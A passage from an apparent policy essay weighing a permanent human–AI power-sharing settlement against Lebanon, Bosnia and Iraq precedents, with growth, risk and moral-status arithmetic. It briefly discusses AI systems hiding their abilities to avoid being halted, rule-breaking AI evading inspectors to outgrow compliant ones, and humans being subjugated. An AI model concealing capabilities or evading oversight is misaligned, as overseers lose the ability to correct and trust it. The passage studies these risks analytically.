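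Mohseni assumes that human leverage shrinks as AI improves and does not derive this from the model. Leverage might not shrink if new kinds of work for people keep appearing. Mohseni also acknowledges that an AI that wanted nothing humans have could leave them alone. But if human leverage does shrink, the settlement would bind only the humans. Something similar happened on a smaller scale in Iraq, where Nouri al-Maliki broke his promise to share the security posts and the rival bloc could not make him keep it.

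### Fast growth below the potential

An economy under a frozen human–AI settlement could grow very fast and still fall far short of what was possible, and the national accounts would show only the growth. At 10 percent a year, the economy would be about 117 times as large after fifty years. If a settlement open to revision had allowed 12 percent, it would have been about 289 times as large, so the freeze would have cost nearly 60 percent of that year's income.

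People could also become poorer while total output rose. If output grew tenfold and the human share of it fell from 100 to 5 percent, human income would halve. Statisticians would therefore need to report human income separately. Income per head would mean little until they decided whether to count AI systems in the population and, if so, whether to count each copy separately.

### Capable institutions that people cannot run

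Government could improve while humans became less able to govern. If AI systems ran the tax offices and power grids well, a score like the World Bank's measure of government effectiveness would rise. But fewer human officials would know how to do the work, and the human veto would lose force, because people could hardly threaten to cut power to data centres that ran their hospitals.

The AI researcher Jan Kulveit and colleagues make a related argument, which Mohseni summarises, that states and economies have served human interests partly because they relied on human labour and thought, and that automation removes this reason.

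Checking whether a ministry could do its job for a week with its AI systems switched off would be a better test than a perception score. Researchers could also record vetoes, listing which side blocked each decision, for how long, and what it received for giving way, as they can for Bosnia's dispute over its EU reform list. Some of this data might be available under Salib and Goldstein's proposal to require AI systems to log how they use computing capacity and disclose information to regulators.

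### Nowhere to leave for and nothing to compare

Emigration has no obvious counterpart under a worldwide settlement, since every country would have the same rules. That would remove an escape that made hundreds of thousands of Bosnians and Lebanese better off. Leaders would also lose a warning of discontent that surveys and growth figures can miss. But discontented people would at least stay and press for reform, whereas emigration may have weakened Lebanon's opposition.

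In Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), Fin Moorhouse argues that even two rival systems could allow comparison and healthy competition, whereas people under a single ruler might have no chance to leave. MacAskill argues that a world government could last longer than other governments because it would face no outside competition.

A worldwide settlement would also leave economists with no countries outside it from which to build a synthetic control. They could compare the world with its own past, but AI would have changed almost everything else at the same time. They could simulate an alternative, as Makdisi and Marktanner did for Lebanon, but the result would again depend heavily on the assumptions. AI systems would probably run the simulation, and they would have a stake in the result.

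Better evidence might be available earlier if countries gave AI systems different rights at different times. Researchers could then compare human incomes, accidents and the speed of lawmaking across countries. These comparisons would be rough, because a country that was confident in its AI systems would probably grant rights sooner. The comparisons would be impossible once every country had adopted the same settlement.

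### The break-even rule with an enormous loss

The break-even rule weighs the yearly cost of a freeze against the cut in annual risk times the loss prevented, which for a civil war is a few years of national income. A conflict with AI that killed or permanently subjugated humanity would destroy all future human income, and the size of that loss depends on how much the future counts. If income stayed constant, the values would be:

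| Discount rate | Loss, in years of income | Cut in annual risk that justifies a 9 percent yearly cost (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 percent | 25 | 0.36 |
| 1 percent | 100 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 percent | 1,000 | 0.009 |

If the loss is worth 1,000 years of income, the required cut in the annual risk of catastrophe is 0.09 ÷ 1,000, or 0.009 percentage points. That is about one catastrophe prevented every 11,000 years. No historical record could confirm a difference that small, since Bosnia's annual war risk is very uncertain even after its long peace. With a loss this large, the rule would justify almost any settlement that someone believed was slightly safer.

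The rule gives a different answer if the danger is temporary but the settlement is permanent. Suppose the risk is concentrated in the few decades when AI systems are becoming powerful and people do not yet know how to make them safe. A permanent freeze that cost 9 percent of income would lose 90 of the 1,000 years, so it would have to cut the total chance of catastrophe by 9 percentage points to break even. Making the future more valuable does not change this, because it increases the loss and the benefit equally. A thirty-year freeze would cost 2.7 years of income and would need to cut the chance by only 0.27 points.

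If the danger would otherwise recur every year, a permanent freeze would again need to cut the danger by only about 0.01 points a year. The result therefore depends heavily on whether people could eventually make AI systems safe without the settlement.

A settlement would also reduce the risk only if it covered the AI systems most likely to cause trouble. Islamic State, for example, never signed Iraq's power-sharing deal. Mohseni shows how systems that break the rules could spread. Suppose law-abiding AI systems leave a fifth of their resources to humans, while others leave nothing. If inspectors catch half of the offenders and confiscate 30 percent of their resources, offenders still keep 85 percent on average, compared with 80 percent for law-abiding systems. If AI systems grow in proportion to what they keep, the offenders will grow faster.

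### Delay and permanent stagnation

A freeze may postpone good things, such as new medicines or the settlement of space. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) recalls his 2003 argument that even very long delays can be worthwhile if they lower existential risk, the risk of losing humanity's whole future. If a civilisation could last a billion years, cutting the chance of losing it by one percentage point would be worth ten million years of delay.

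The economist Charles Jones reached a more conditional result, which Bostrom also summarises. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them but extra years of life keep their value, so safety becomes a kind of luxury good. A rich society may do best to give up some growth for it. In later work, Jones asked how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant annual risk of extinction. He found that the answer depends heavily on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls, and that people should tolerate much more risk if AI also lowers death rates.

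Both arguments favour a settlement that delays progress in return for safety, but not one that ends progress. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) counts permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches the technological level it could have reached, as an existential catastrophe alongside extinction. It also counts a future that is technologically advanced but irreparably bad, which would fit a fast-growing economy that left humans a tiny share.

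By this standard, a permanent freeze can be one of the disasters it was meant to prevent. Losing 9 percent of future income forever would hardly count as drastic, but losing 90 percent would, and by the same arithmetic it would be as bad as a 90 percent chance of losing everything. A frozen settlement is therefore easiest to defend when the loss is modest or when people can still get out of it.

People alive today have a further reason to object to delay. Bostrom's 2026 paper considers only their interests, and supposes that they have 40 more years to live on average, or 1,400 if superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) ended ageing. If launching it carried a probability x of killing everyone, it would still raise life expectancy as long as:

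(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97 percent. Bostrom's fuller models usually recommend waiting a few years while safety improves, and longer if people care less about the distant future. In *Full Speed Ahead*, Haggstrom finds the case for haste abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom's calculation also leaves out everyone not yet born, as he makes clear. But the harm it measures is real. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and a veto that delayed a cure for ageing would cause deaths as surely as a war does.

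### Whose losses count

Cost estimates for Lebanon or Bosnia add up people's losses, but in a settlement with AI, the AI systems' losses may matter too. *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* (2023) describes the risks on both sides. If people deny rights to AI systems that are in fact persons, they may delete someone to save \$10 a month. If they grant full rights to systems that are not persons, they may sacrifice human interests for nothing, and even a safety test could count as a violation of the systems' rights.

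Most works on human–AI conflict avoid the question of whether AI systems matter morally in their own right. Bostrom's 2026 paper sets aside digital minds with moral status, and Mohseni makes no claim about what AI systems experience. Salib and Goldstein defend AI rights as a means to human safety, and accept that people could override those rights for the same purpose.

Counting AI losses could strengthen or weaken the case for a settlement. If AI systems can suffer, a war or a mass shutdown would be worse than if only human losses counted, but so would a freeze that kept billions of them in bad conditions. Weighting AI systems by number would favor whichever side could multiply faster, and AI systems can copy themselves. Fixed shares of power would remove the incentive to multiply, but they would also make an honest count politically dangerous, as in Lebanon.

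Some people would also lose more than others. Mohseni finds that if an AI can buy what it needs from several competing groups of people, each group gets no more than it would without a deal. Only people who control something scarce, such as the supply of advanced chips, keep their bargaining power. They might hold the human veto and collect its rewards on everyone's behalf, much as party leaders in Lebanon and Iraq do for their communities.

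### What a review date would change

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill proposes that major new laws and institutions should expire unless their members renew them, for example after twenty years. He names AI rights as a subject that people do not yet know enough about to settle permanently. His precedent is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network. Its founders signed interim agreements, began negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. The temporary terms helped persuade other countries to join the United States.

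A review date greatly reduces the harm a freeze can do, as the thirty-year example shows, but it may hurt whichever side is growing weaker. Moorhouse illustrates why with two great powers in a race that would leave the winner with 10,000 units of resources and the loser with 1. If each power values every tenfold increase equally, an even chance of winning is worth only 100 units to it, so both would much prefer a guaranteed 5,000. A power with a 99 percent chance of winning would value the gamble at about 9,100 units and refuse an even split. If AI systems grew stronger every year, humans would be wise to settle early and would have reason to fear the review.

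Both sides might also race to gain strength before the review date, which could break the original deal. Johnson found that temporary post-war deals did poorly, which is a reason to take this risk seriously. Humans might not know how strong the AI was. Mohseni shows that an AI has reason to hide its abilities if people would halt a highly capable one, whether or not its goals are harmful.

An expiry date would not guarantee that the arrangement ended, either. MacAskill warns that a group in power for ten years could use that time to secure the next twenty, and then the next forty.

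The rule for what happens if the review fails therefore matters as much as the review's date. If the whole settlement lapsed, the weaker side would lose its protection when it most needed it. If everything continued until both sides agreed to a change, the review could stall, as Iraq's did. Drafters could instead make the protections against attack permanent and let vetoes over ordinary laws lapse unless both sides renewed them. They would also need to decide carefully how to measure the time limit, because AI systems might change more in two years than a country does in twenty. MacAskill suggests that a law could expire after a set amount of computation instead of a set number of years.
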